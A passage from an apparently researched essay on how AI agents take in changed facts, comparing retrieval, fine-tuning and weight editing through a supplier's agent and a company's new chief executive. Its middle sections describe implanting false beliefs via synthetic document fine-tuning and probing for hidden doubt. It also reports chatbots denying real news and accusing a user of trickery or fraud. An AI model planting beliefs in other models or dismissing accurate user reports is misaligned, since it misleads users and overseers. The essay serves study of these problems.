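The models that these studies trained or edited were all small, and several were old. A more recent study tested a commercial model, but it covers only search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on 225 facts that changed after its cutoff of 16 February 2026, including football transfers, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, explains that it is hard to write questions that require a search because models differ in their training data and cutoffs. Using only facts that changed after the latest cutoff among the models avoids most of this problem.

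| Test of GPT-5.6 Luna | Without search | With its own web search |
|---|---|---|
| Open question ("Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?") | 23.3% | 93.5% |
| Claim check ("Is the following accurate?") | 55.7% | 97.5% |

The percentages leave out cases where Luna declined to answer. Without search, it answered only 103 open questions and got 24 right, while with search it answered 201 and got 188 right. If Luna was asked one open question for each of the 225 facts, search raised the share it got right from about 11% to about 84%. The 55.7% for claim checks is close to what guessing would give, since half the claims were true.

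One of the 11 claims that Luna judged wrongly with search closely resembles the Harrow case. PayPal replaced its chief executive, Alex Chriss, with Enrique Lores on 1 March 2026. Five months later, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether it was accurate that Chriss was the chief executive. Luna searched once, put Chriss's name in the query, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes.

With search, the size of the model mattered surprisingly little. Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-model configurations the same ten search results for each fact. The open model gpt-oss-20b answered 95.4% of the open questions correctly, Luna 91.8%, and Qwen3 8B 85.8%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new model, also found that a smaller model with search easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. This makes it less likely that retrieval's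 lead is limited to old, weak models.

The Luna figures don't show that search beats training, because nobody trained Luna on the same 225 facts. A newer model with a later cutoff might know many of them without searching. But in April the supplier can't wait for that model to be released.

### What the comparisons leave out

All of these tests guarantee that the answer is in the store, except for Luna's own web search, where the right page might not have turned up. In the comparison with fixed results, the search engine left the right page out of its top ten for 62 of the 223 facts, so the researchers added it to the list, which no one would do for a real agent.

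A page that contains the answer is also less useful when the model has to find it among search results than when it is already in the context. Walters and colleagues asked models whether 50 outdated sports claims, each naming a player's former club, were accurate. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of them when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the page was already in the prompt. Several of the other comparisons always place the top results in the context, so they don't test whether a model can pick out the right page to read.

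The comparisons also put training at a disadvantage. Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy rose with every paraphrase they added, up to the ten they tried, and the LoRA runs in the WikiBigEdit and Chronos studies used small matrices. All of these comparisons used far less generated text per document than Yang, Band and colleagues did in their experiment with books. A fairer comparison would probably narrow the gap, but even in that experiment training did worse than giving the model the text.

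All the tests score answers, and none has a model send a letter or make a payment, which is the most important omission for the supplier. The closest is a task in *MedKIT* that asks for a treatment recommendation without mentioning the comparison that the update changed. No method usefully improved the models' recommendations, including the training that had added 49 points on the direct question. The models did recommend better treatments when the researchers gave them the right evidence. "Send the contract notice" also doesn't mention what changed, so a search on those words would probably return the contract and miss the press release.

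## What does the agent do when its weights and a retrieved text disagree?

Suppose the agent does find the press release. It now has "Reyes" in its context and "Lind" in its weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and retrieval corrects the agent only if the agent uses the text instead of what is in its weights.

### The margin between two answers

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measures the choice as a difference between two log-probabilities:

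M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

q is the question, c is the text in the context, y_mem is the answer the model gives without any text ("Lind"), and y_alt is the competing answer ("Reyes"). Suppose that without the press release the model gives "Lind" a probability of 0.5 and "Reyes" 0.01. M is then log(0.01 / 0.5), or −3.9. If the press release changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, M rises to 1.1. A positive M means that "Reyes" is more probable than "Lind", and the further M is from zero, the larger the ratio of the more probable answer to the less probable one. M compares only these two answers, so it misses cases where the model is more likely to write something else, such as a warning that its sources disagree.

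### Four passages about Harrow Foods

Anand tests each fact with four kinds of passage, and the supplier's agent could encounter all four. Lind still ran Harrow in February, so a passage naming Reyes as chief executive at that time was false.

| Passage | Date of the task | Right answer | Always trust the text | Always trust memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing: newsletter naming Lind | February | Lind | Right | Right |
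| True update: press release announcing Reyes | April | Reyes | Right | Wrong |
| Plain falsehood: blog post naming Reyes | February | Lind | Wrong | Right |
| Falsehood with claimed authority: email "from Harrow's board" naming Reyes | February | Lind | Wrong | Right |

An agent that trusts its memory gets three of the four right, but it would get every update wrong, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. If it trusts the text instead, anyone with a blog can change its beliefs. All three conflicting passages name Reyes, so the agent can't judge them by the name alone. It has to use the date, the source and how each passage describes the change.

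Making a model more sceptical in general probably won't help much. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested a similar problem, how models respond to claims from other AI agents. On MMLU questions, models resisted 74.9% of wrong claims and accepted 59.6% of right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that a model can't work out for itself, they resisted 17.8% of wrong claims and accepted 94.3% of right ones. Six methods meant to reduce conformity mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Working out the answer independently did help when the model could complete the reasoning, but an agent can't work out whom Harrow appointed by reasoning, so it would need a second source.

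### What moves the choice in current models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with one sentence stating a false answer. The table shows how often the models repeated that answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence before the question | Sentence after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
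|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. So the instruction mattered most, at least for the three closed models. This instruction can also keep the agent from using what it knows about earlier years, as it did in the comparison with Chronos.

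A sentence placed before a question is normally there to be used, which may partly explain the alarming figures in the first column. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of Claude Opus 5, makes this point about its own results: a model that adopts an unsupported record may simply be doing the task competently. The models in Jeripity Venkata's test also answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without help, so their weights often held no correct answer. These reasons can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, even when the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer.

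The second column suggests that an agent will be harder to correct once it has written "notify Lind" in its plan. The supplier could avoid this by making the agent search before it plans. But the second message in that test also opened with a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the drop.

After committing to an answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the retrieved text's answer on 95% of questions about the least-known subjects and 71% of those about the best-known. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models and found that larger ones relied more on memory. For company founders and headquarters, the models answered from memory only 7% of the time on average, partly because many of them had never learned the fact. These results suggest that a retrieved text would easily displace the answer "Lind", which is good in April but bad in February.

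However, the post of chief executive changes hands, and that may make the model's old answer harder to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the context was least effective at changing a model's answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but mostly tested stable facts. If the first result holds more widely, retrieval works least well on the facts that most need updating.

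The weights can also hold both versions of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models could sometimes produce the newer fact when the prompt included a time cue but otherwise favored the older one. The rate ranged from 4% to 10%. Sometimes the weights are more current than the text. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages often led models to give older answers even when they might have learned newer ones. A model trained on news of Reyes's appointment could still answer "Lind" after reading the January newsletter.

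In arithmetic tests on nine models, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted false answers more readily when they already gave those answers some probability. An agent would therefore probably believe a false rumour that Harrow's finance director had taken over more readily than one that a film star had.

The source of a text also affects which claim a model prefers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting tables about invented people and organisations, so the models could not rely on memory. They generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim of a less credible source could reverse the preference. The supplier's store may hold dozens of documents naming Lind and a single press release naming Reyes, so repetition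 could favour Lind. Source labels are also text, so anyone who can tamper with the store could forge them.

Dates can mislead a model in the same way. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) kept two conflicting versions of a text and their revision dates fixed, and found that changing only the recorded collection dates was enough to redirect answers. Re-uploading the January newsletter could therefore mislead the model even if the text still shows its original date.

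These percentages depend heavily on wording. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing the form of the question, for example to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points (80 in the paper's abstract). All 31 models followed the text more often when it elaborated the false claim in a fluent passage. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the supplier's agent will behave with its own instructions and documents.

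The agent can report the disagreement instead of silently picking a side. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gives separate scores for whether a model follows a document and whether its reply mentions the conflict. An agent about to send a contract notice would often be right to tell a member of staff first that the records disagree. Models may not do this unprompted. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually chose one of the two conflicting answers.

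### Assistants that denied the news

In several incidents, models have been too reluctant to accept what they read, whereas in these experiments they seem too willing. In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model what year it was. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, the model insisted that it was still 2024, the last year in its training data, and accused him of trying to trick it. News articles, images and screenshots of search results didn't persuade it.

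Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he did, the model checked the headlines he had given it and accepted the date. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, as BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts. The search results might have worked because a user can't fake them as easily as a screenshot, but one exchange can't establish that.

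Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning still showed the conflict when search was turned on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from about February 2026, quotes the model's reasoning after a search for who led the US Department of War. The reasoning described the results from 2026 as suggesting "alternate reality or satire", but the model then gave the right name. The post's author found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. That is less reassuring in an agent, which might take several actions while treating the whole task as fiction.

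On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked four assistants why the United States had invaded. Its article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first said the invasion hadn't happened as of its cutoff, then searched and summarised the morning's events correctly. Gemini also got the news right. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes a reply from Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, suggesting that the user had seen misinformation.

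Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched and answered correctly. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud. Doubting a user's startling claim is reasonable, but it should have led to a search.

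Such denials are probably unusual when search works. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC reporting, over two weeks in February 2026. The best systems got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but lost 11–13% when they answered in their own words.

### A thousand edits and the facts nobody edited

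How an agent handles a conflict can also depend on earlier updates to its weights. Anand made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5 7B, using facts from CounterFact, then tested the model on 174 other facts. The unedited model had known all of these confidently, and none shared a subject with an edit. Before and after the edits, Anand measured M for each fact with the four kinds of passage.

One version of the model was edited using LoRA with cautious settings, and another using MEMIT in batches of 100. The LoRA version scored 0.6275 on MMLU, the same as before the edits, but it separated the cases less sharply. On plain falsehoods, the standard deviation of its margins across the 174 facts fell by 36%.

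A narrower spread of margins does no harm by itself if their order stays the same. Anand tested the order with a risk-coverage curve. Suppose the supplier lets the agent act only when M is far from zero and sends the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the agent handles, and risk is the share of those it gets wrong. The curve shows the risk at each level of coverage when cases are added in order from most to least confident. The area under the curve is the average of those risks, so a smaller area is better.

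Suppose an agent makes four decisions, one of them wrong. The risk is the share of wrong decisions among its most confident one, two, three and then all four. If the wrong decision is the least confident, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. The agent is right three times out of four in both cases, but in the second its confidence is misleading.

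| Change to Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise matched in size to an edit | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Heavy random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |

Among the quarter of decisions with the largest confidence margins, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. These are the decisions the supplier would let the agent make alone. On the typical fact, LoRA shifted the model toward its weights and MEMIT shifted it slightly toward the document, yet the area rose by about the same amount with both. Instructing the agent to trust documents more, or less, would therefore probably not fix the problem.

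Comparing LoRA with matched noise overstates the effect, making it look about twenty times as large as chance damage. LoRA also tripled the model's perplexity, and noise heavy enough to nearly triple it raised the area by 0.088, close to LoRA's 0.107. Anand responds that this noise also sharply lowered the MMLU score, whereas LoRA didn't. MEMIT is more convincing because it raised perplexity only slightly and still did as much harm as LoRA.

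It is also unclear how much the LoRA result depends on the facts being taught. With more aggressive LoRA settings, Anand trained each edit towards the answer to some other fact, and after 100 edits the margins bunched together almost as much as when each edit was trained towards its own answer. Anand therefore treats the result at those settings as a side effect of fine-tuning, but reports no such check for the cautious version. A supplier who fine-tunes a model would have the damage whether or not the facts caused it.

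Anand then tested the models with real retrieval. The store held a correct document, an outdated one and an adversarial one for each fact, plus 600 unrelated documents. Anand ran the search once and gave every version of the model the same three results, so only the weights differed. Accuracy fell from 0.592 for the unedited model to 0.471 after LoRA and 0.454 after MEMIT. It was only 0.029 after AlphaEdit, but those edits had reduced the model to guessing on MMLU. AlphaEdit's edit success had stayed at 100%, so a standard editing test would not have detected the damage.

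The study is a preprint by one author, and 174 facts is a small sample. The store was deliberately built to contain conflicts. Every search returned all three competing documents, two of them misleading, and an ordinary company's files would rarely be that bad. On a second model, Mistral 7B, the rise in area after LoRA was 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. Each rise is at least ten times the largest for matched noise, so the harm appears in both models, but its size is uncertain. After MEMIT, the margins also did not predict which individual facts the model would get wrong with retrieval.

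### Testing the combination

Updating the weights can thus damage an agent's use of retrieval, even on facts the update never touched. A supplier therefore can't assume that an editor and a search system that score well separately will work well together. Ovadia and colleagues similarly found that training made Mistral 7B slightly worse at answering news questions with search. But Anand didn't test ordinary continued pretraining, and three corrections about customers' chief executives are far fewer than 1,000 edits, so neither would necessarily do as much harm.

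Before replacing its agent's model, the supplier could give the old and new versions the same set of documents, some current, some outdated and some false. It should compare how many answers each version gets right, and how often each is wrong when its margin is large.

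## Does an updated agent believe the new fact or only repeat it?

Counting right answers can't show how much of an agent's behaviour an update has changed. An agent that answers "Reyes" when asked may still address the contract notice to Lind.

An agent that had absorbed the fact more deeply would put Reyes on the notice without a reminder. It would draw consequences, such as that a contract Lind signed in April needs a second look. It would keep to "Reyes" if a colleague insisted on "Lind" without evidence. The model's internal vectors for "Reyes runs Harrow Foods" would also resemble those for other sentences it treats as true. Portability scores measure only whether the agent draws consequences.

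### Planting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used these signs to test what they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were invented events from just before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were plausible technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or claims that contradict basic science (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). False facts make the test cleaner because a model that acts on one almost certainly didn't learn it in its original training.

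For each fact, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, and used it in three ways. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions and kept the one that worked best. For the weight editor AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence edits. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbook pages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained on the mixture with LoRA. At about 500 tokens each, the generated documents came to 20 million tokens per fact.

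One test checked whether a model used a new fact in related tasks that didn't mention it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Another model then judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and document training both changed most replies, though less reliably for the most absurd facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to change them.

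Prompting did much worse once the researchers challenged the fact. They warned the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a passage that stated the fact, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Models with the fact in their instructions often abandoned it. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented world. Longer reasoning rarely led them to reject the fact. In a test of six facts on Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

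The facts that contradict basic knowledge were held less firmly. Whether the model trained on the false law of gravity "believed" it depended on the kind of question. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticise a passage containing it.

A model could also pass some of these tests by pretending to believe the fact. To check this, the researchers told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend the fact was true. It answered direct questions convincingly but did poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Document training therefore seems to do more than teach a model to pretend.

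### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector h that a statement produces in one layer and calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The researchers fitted the probe's parameters, w and b, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied the probe to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real one as false. The most absurd facts were again the exception.

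In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the vectors that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They fitted a probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probe detected most of the falsehoods. It missed only plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, namely all the invented events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

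But a model may represent two statements differently without disbelieving either. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have been detecting traces of that style.

### Why varied documents reach further

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only their variety. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on varied documents did much better on tasks related to the new fact and its consequences. Abonizio and colleagues tested their models with questions about the articles, where variety matters least. That may explain why they saw so little benefit from mixing styles once they removed the question-and-answer text.

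The descriptions spelled out some consequences of each fact, so a model could have remembered a consequence instead of working it out. But the paraphrases came from the same descriptions and did worse than the varied documents, so remembering the descriptions can't be the whole explanation. The varied documents may, however, have added other consequences that a model could remember.

The documents' apparent credibility made little difference. Replacing well-known people and institutions with invented ones, or removing them altogether, barely changed the results. If the same holds for company news, a model could learn from a forged memo about as well as from Harrow's own press release.

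Document training also made models mention the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting each generated document with a special marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without such precautions, the supplier's agent might start mentioning Reyes in letters to other customers.

### Can a fact in the prompt go deeper?

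Synthetic document fine-tuning needs new training for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever fact someone placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents supporting many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and then gave the model facts it had never trained on.

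The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model did nearly as well as 25 comparison models, each trained on documents about a single fact. However, it abandoned the fact more often than they did when a user pushed back, and it cited the prompt more often on practical tasks.

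These results support the earlier finding that placing a fact in a prompt produces a shallow belief, while training on documents about the fact produces the deepest one. But they also show that training can change how much a model relies on its prompt, so a belief need not be shallow just because the fact is kept outside the weights.

The scoring exaggerates how badly the original model did, at least for the supplier's purposes. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, and the scoring counted this as a failure. In a smaller test, it acted on the fact in 30% of replies, but only 8% of replies did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count citations as failures because they want to study how models behave under false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing them. For the supplier, "according to Harrow's press release of 3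 March" is the better answer, since staff can check it.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate in several tests, but they warn that the model may just have learned to stop mentioning its source. They looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, which translates a vector from the middle of the model into the words it makes more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a falsehood. In the trained model, the lens results were much the same for a false fact as for a true one.

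The reading for the original model is hard to reconcile with the probe results of Slocum and colleagues, in which prompted falsehoods looked true. The studies used different models, prompts and tools. Sutradhar and Roger also had the original model process replies written by the trained model, because the original would not assert the falsehood itself. Readings from inside a model are useful evidence of what it believes, but they don't yet agree.

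Both studies implanted falsehoods, so they are only indirect evidence about true updates. "Reyes runs Harrow" should be easier to implant than a false law of gravity, because nothing else the model knows makes it unlikely. Across the 24 facts, the model's probability of giving the false answer beforehand explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most measures. However, the prompt-trained model did poorly with events after its cutoff, the ones a supplier needs. It had no earlier knowledge of them and tended to credit the prompt.

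Implanting falsehoods may also do damage that training on true documents would not. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. The prompt-trained model kept most of this ability. Neither study tested whether training on true news has the same effect.

### What else should change when one fact changes?

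Testing whether an agent draws the right consequences from a new fact requires knowing what those consequences are. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows. For example, someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots can't tell from that fact alone whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else.

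Harrow's announcement leaves similar gaps. Lind may have retired, moved to the board or joined a competitor. Reyes probably signs new contracts, but the bank may still require Lind's signature until Harrow changes its instructions. An agent's conclusions should depend on its other beliefs about companies and banks, so two agents could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same press release. A tester would need to know an agent's other beliefs before marking its conclusions wrong.

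A typical edit also leaves out the source. The editing software treats "The chief executive of Harrow Foods is Reyes" the same way whether it came from Harrow's board or from a prankster. An agent shouldn't pursue every consequence of an edit, because, as Hase and colleagues point out, it has other goals. At some point the supplier's agent has to stop checking and send the notice.

It is also hard to control how strongly a model holds the new belief. A model can give "Reyes" a probability of 95% as its next word and then write that it is only 80% sure. An edit that changes the probability may not change the written statement. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of training on one sentence count as rational revision, because next-word training never required the model to revise its beliefs as the world changed.

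To get a standard they could calculate exactly, they built an artificial world of 100,000 facts based on Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely, as where a person studied affects what job they probably have. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about this world. A separate statistical model calculated what a rational reader of the same sentences should believe. For a basic fact, it used

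P(o) = (1 + nₒ) / (K + N)

Here nₒ is the number of sentences that give answer o, N is the number of sentences on that question and K is the number of possible answers. Suppose nine sentences name Lind, none names Reyes, and there are no other candidates. Reyes has a probability of 1/11, or 0.09. Counting the press release as one more sentence raises this only to 2/12, or 0.17. The press release would have to count as 189 sentences to raise the probability to 0.95. Hase and colleagues weighted each edit as either 1,000 sentences or just enough sentences to give the new answer a probability of at least 0.95.

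For a fact that depends on another, the calculation adds up the possibilities:

P(d) = Σᵤ P(d | u) P(u)

If 80% of chief executives sign their company's contracts, and Reyes is chief executive with probability 0.95, the probability that Reyes is chief executive and signs the company's contracts is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. By this standard, an agent would also be mistaken to become certain that Reyes signs.

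The researchers then edited the model with a very small LoRA update. The edits worked on the sentences they targeted and hardly affected facts about other people. But they usually failed when they should also have changed a second answer about the same person, such as their occupation. The model gave the right second answer 97% of the time before the edits, but gave the new right answer 1% of the time afterwards. It also didn't reliably accept a sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

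The model was tiny and handled logic poorly even before the edits, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. Their standard also has no dates, so it treats a sentence from January and one from April as competing evidence about a single fixed answer. A sensible reader would conclude from one reliable press release that Lind had left the job, however many older articles named Lind. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a model follows through the consequences of a new fact than about how quickly it should give up an outdated one.

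### Does a record in a store count as a belief?

With retrieval, the name "Reyes" may stay in a file for weeks before the agent looks it up. Does the agent believe the new fact in the meantime? Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked a similar question about people in *The extended mind*. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too.

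Inga had a belief about the address before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had one before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. In their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and information outside the skull can play that role. They list four features that make Otto's case convincing.

| Otto and his notebook | The supplier's agent and its files |
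|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it | The agent may act without searching |
| He can easily get at the information | A search may miss the fact or put an old version first |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | Models often adopt retrieved text, but not always |
| He accepted the information earlier and wrote it down for that reason | This fits the agent's own notes better than files added by others |

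Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, and they expect the internet to fail on several counts for most people. By the same reasoning, notes that software loads before every step are good candidates for an agent's beliefs, while a web page the agent might happen to find is a poor one. The supplier's files fall in between. Requiring the agent to search them before every notice would make them more like Otto's notebook. So would having the agent accept their contents automatically, but then anyone who tampered with the files could change what the agent believes.

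Weiskopf makes the main objection in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* (2008), where he argues that beliefs normally change together but notebook entries don't. His example is Waldo, who writes down the museum's address and later hears that a bypass has replaced the building. Waldo remembers the news, but his notebook still lists the museum on 53rd Street. If he also wrote that the museum café makes good coffee, that entry stays too. The larger the notebook, the more likely he is to forget that it contains an entry the news has made false.

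The supplier's files have this fault. Adding Harrow's press release doesn't correct the address book or the agent's February note. Weiskopf accepts that external records could count as beliefs if a person or device reliably updated the related entries, but he thinks hardly anyone does this. CUPMEM, the memory system that Chao and colleagues built to look for the indirect effects of new information, is an attempt at that kind of updating. Another reply is that an agent can combine its records when it acts. If a search returns both the February note and the press release, with their dates, the agent can still choose Reyes.

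Weiskopf's objection also applies to facts edited into a model's weights. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, editing stored the new fact in the weights but changed almost none of the model's related answers. If beliefs must change together, storing a fact in the weights isn't enough to make it a belief.

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, objects that the notebook affects Otto only through what he thinks when he reads it. If he misread "53rd" as "51st", he would walk to 51st Street. Gertler concludes that only present thoughts are strictly part of the mind, which excludes stored memories as well as the notebook. An agent's files, like the notebook, affect it only when it reads them, but its weights affect every word the model produces. "Lind" can go from the weights into the recipient field without the agent looking it up.

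Gertler also worries that two people could share one notebook and so share the same beliefs. Sharing of this kind is ordinary for software and often an advantage. If all the supplier's agents rely on one address book, a single correction reaches them all.

If an agent's beliefs are what it treats as true when it answers and acts, an entry in a store counts as a belief to the extent that the agent regularly consults and follows it. The supplier can test whether it does.

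### More right answers or wider effects

Retrieval gave more right answers than training in most of the direct comparisons, but it can affect only tasks in which the agent searches for the fact and finds it. When Slocum and colleagues tested prompting, the fact was always in the prompt, and it influenced related tasks about as well as document training did. Retrieval with a perfect search could do roughly that well at best. Training can also affect tasks in which nothing triggers a search, and "send the contract notice" may be one of them.

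Getting a new fact to spread this far takes a lot of text. In those experiments, the implanted facts usually began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the main tests covered one fact at a time, not thousands, such as who heads each of ten thousand customers. *MedKIT* suggests that lighter training may not be enough, because its treatment recommendations did not improve.

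A deeply held belief may also be harder to replace. When Reyes leaves Harrow, the supplier can correct the address book in a minute, but an agent trained to defend the answer "Reyes" may argue with a colleague who tells it that Reyes has left.

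## Can weights and an external store divide the work?

An agent is less likely to argue for an outdated name if its weights never held that name. Some designs therefore keep facts such as "Reyes runs Harrow Foods" in a database and leave language and reasoning to the weights. Others turn stored documents into weights so the agent can use their contents without reading them. A fact can also start in a store and move into the weights once it has settled.

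Except for one described at the end, these designs change the weights, so a supplier whose agent runs on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra can't use them. The evidence also comes from small models. The largest in the main tests has 14 billion weights, and the models trained from the start to use a database have fewer than 400 million.

### Training a model to look facts up

Ordinary training puts a chief executive's name into a model's weights by training the model to predict, for example, "Reyes" after "the chief executive of Harrow Foods is". Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) removed that training signal in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Their design is now known as a limited memory language model, or LMLM.

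They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model on the results, and ran that model over about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each pairing a subject and a relation with a value. The smaller model also inserted a lookup into the text before each fact's value. For Harrow, the training text would read roughly "The chief executive of Harrow Foods is [look up: Harrow Foods, chief executive → Reyes] Reyes."

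The new model then trains on this text with a loss that skips the returned values:

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), for every t not in M

M is the set of positions that hold returned values, so the bracketed "Reyes" adds nothing to the sum, however low a probability the model gave it. The model does train on the words of the lookup, so it learns to look up Harrow's chief executive at this point. It also trains on the second "Reyes", but by then the name is in its context and the model only has to copy it.

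In use, the model starts a lookup by writing a marker, followed by the subject and relation. Software finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues writing.

Zhao and colleagues trained LMLMs of 124 million to 382 million weights, each alongside an ordinary model of the same size. They scored biographies by the share of statements that a trusted source supported. The largest LMLM scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model of its size and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large. Without the database, the LMLM's score fell to 12.8%. It still completed 38.5% of short factual statements, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the ordinary model. Its weights had therefore kept some facts, or at least enough information for the model to guess well.

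With models of 355 million weights, the LMLM did better than plain retrieval on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) but worse on the short statements (58.7% against 75.8%). These differences may not be due to the method alone, because the scores listed for the ordinary model match those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on different text.

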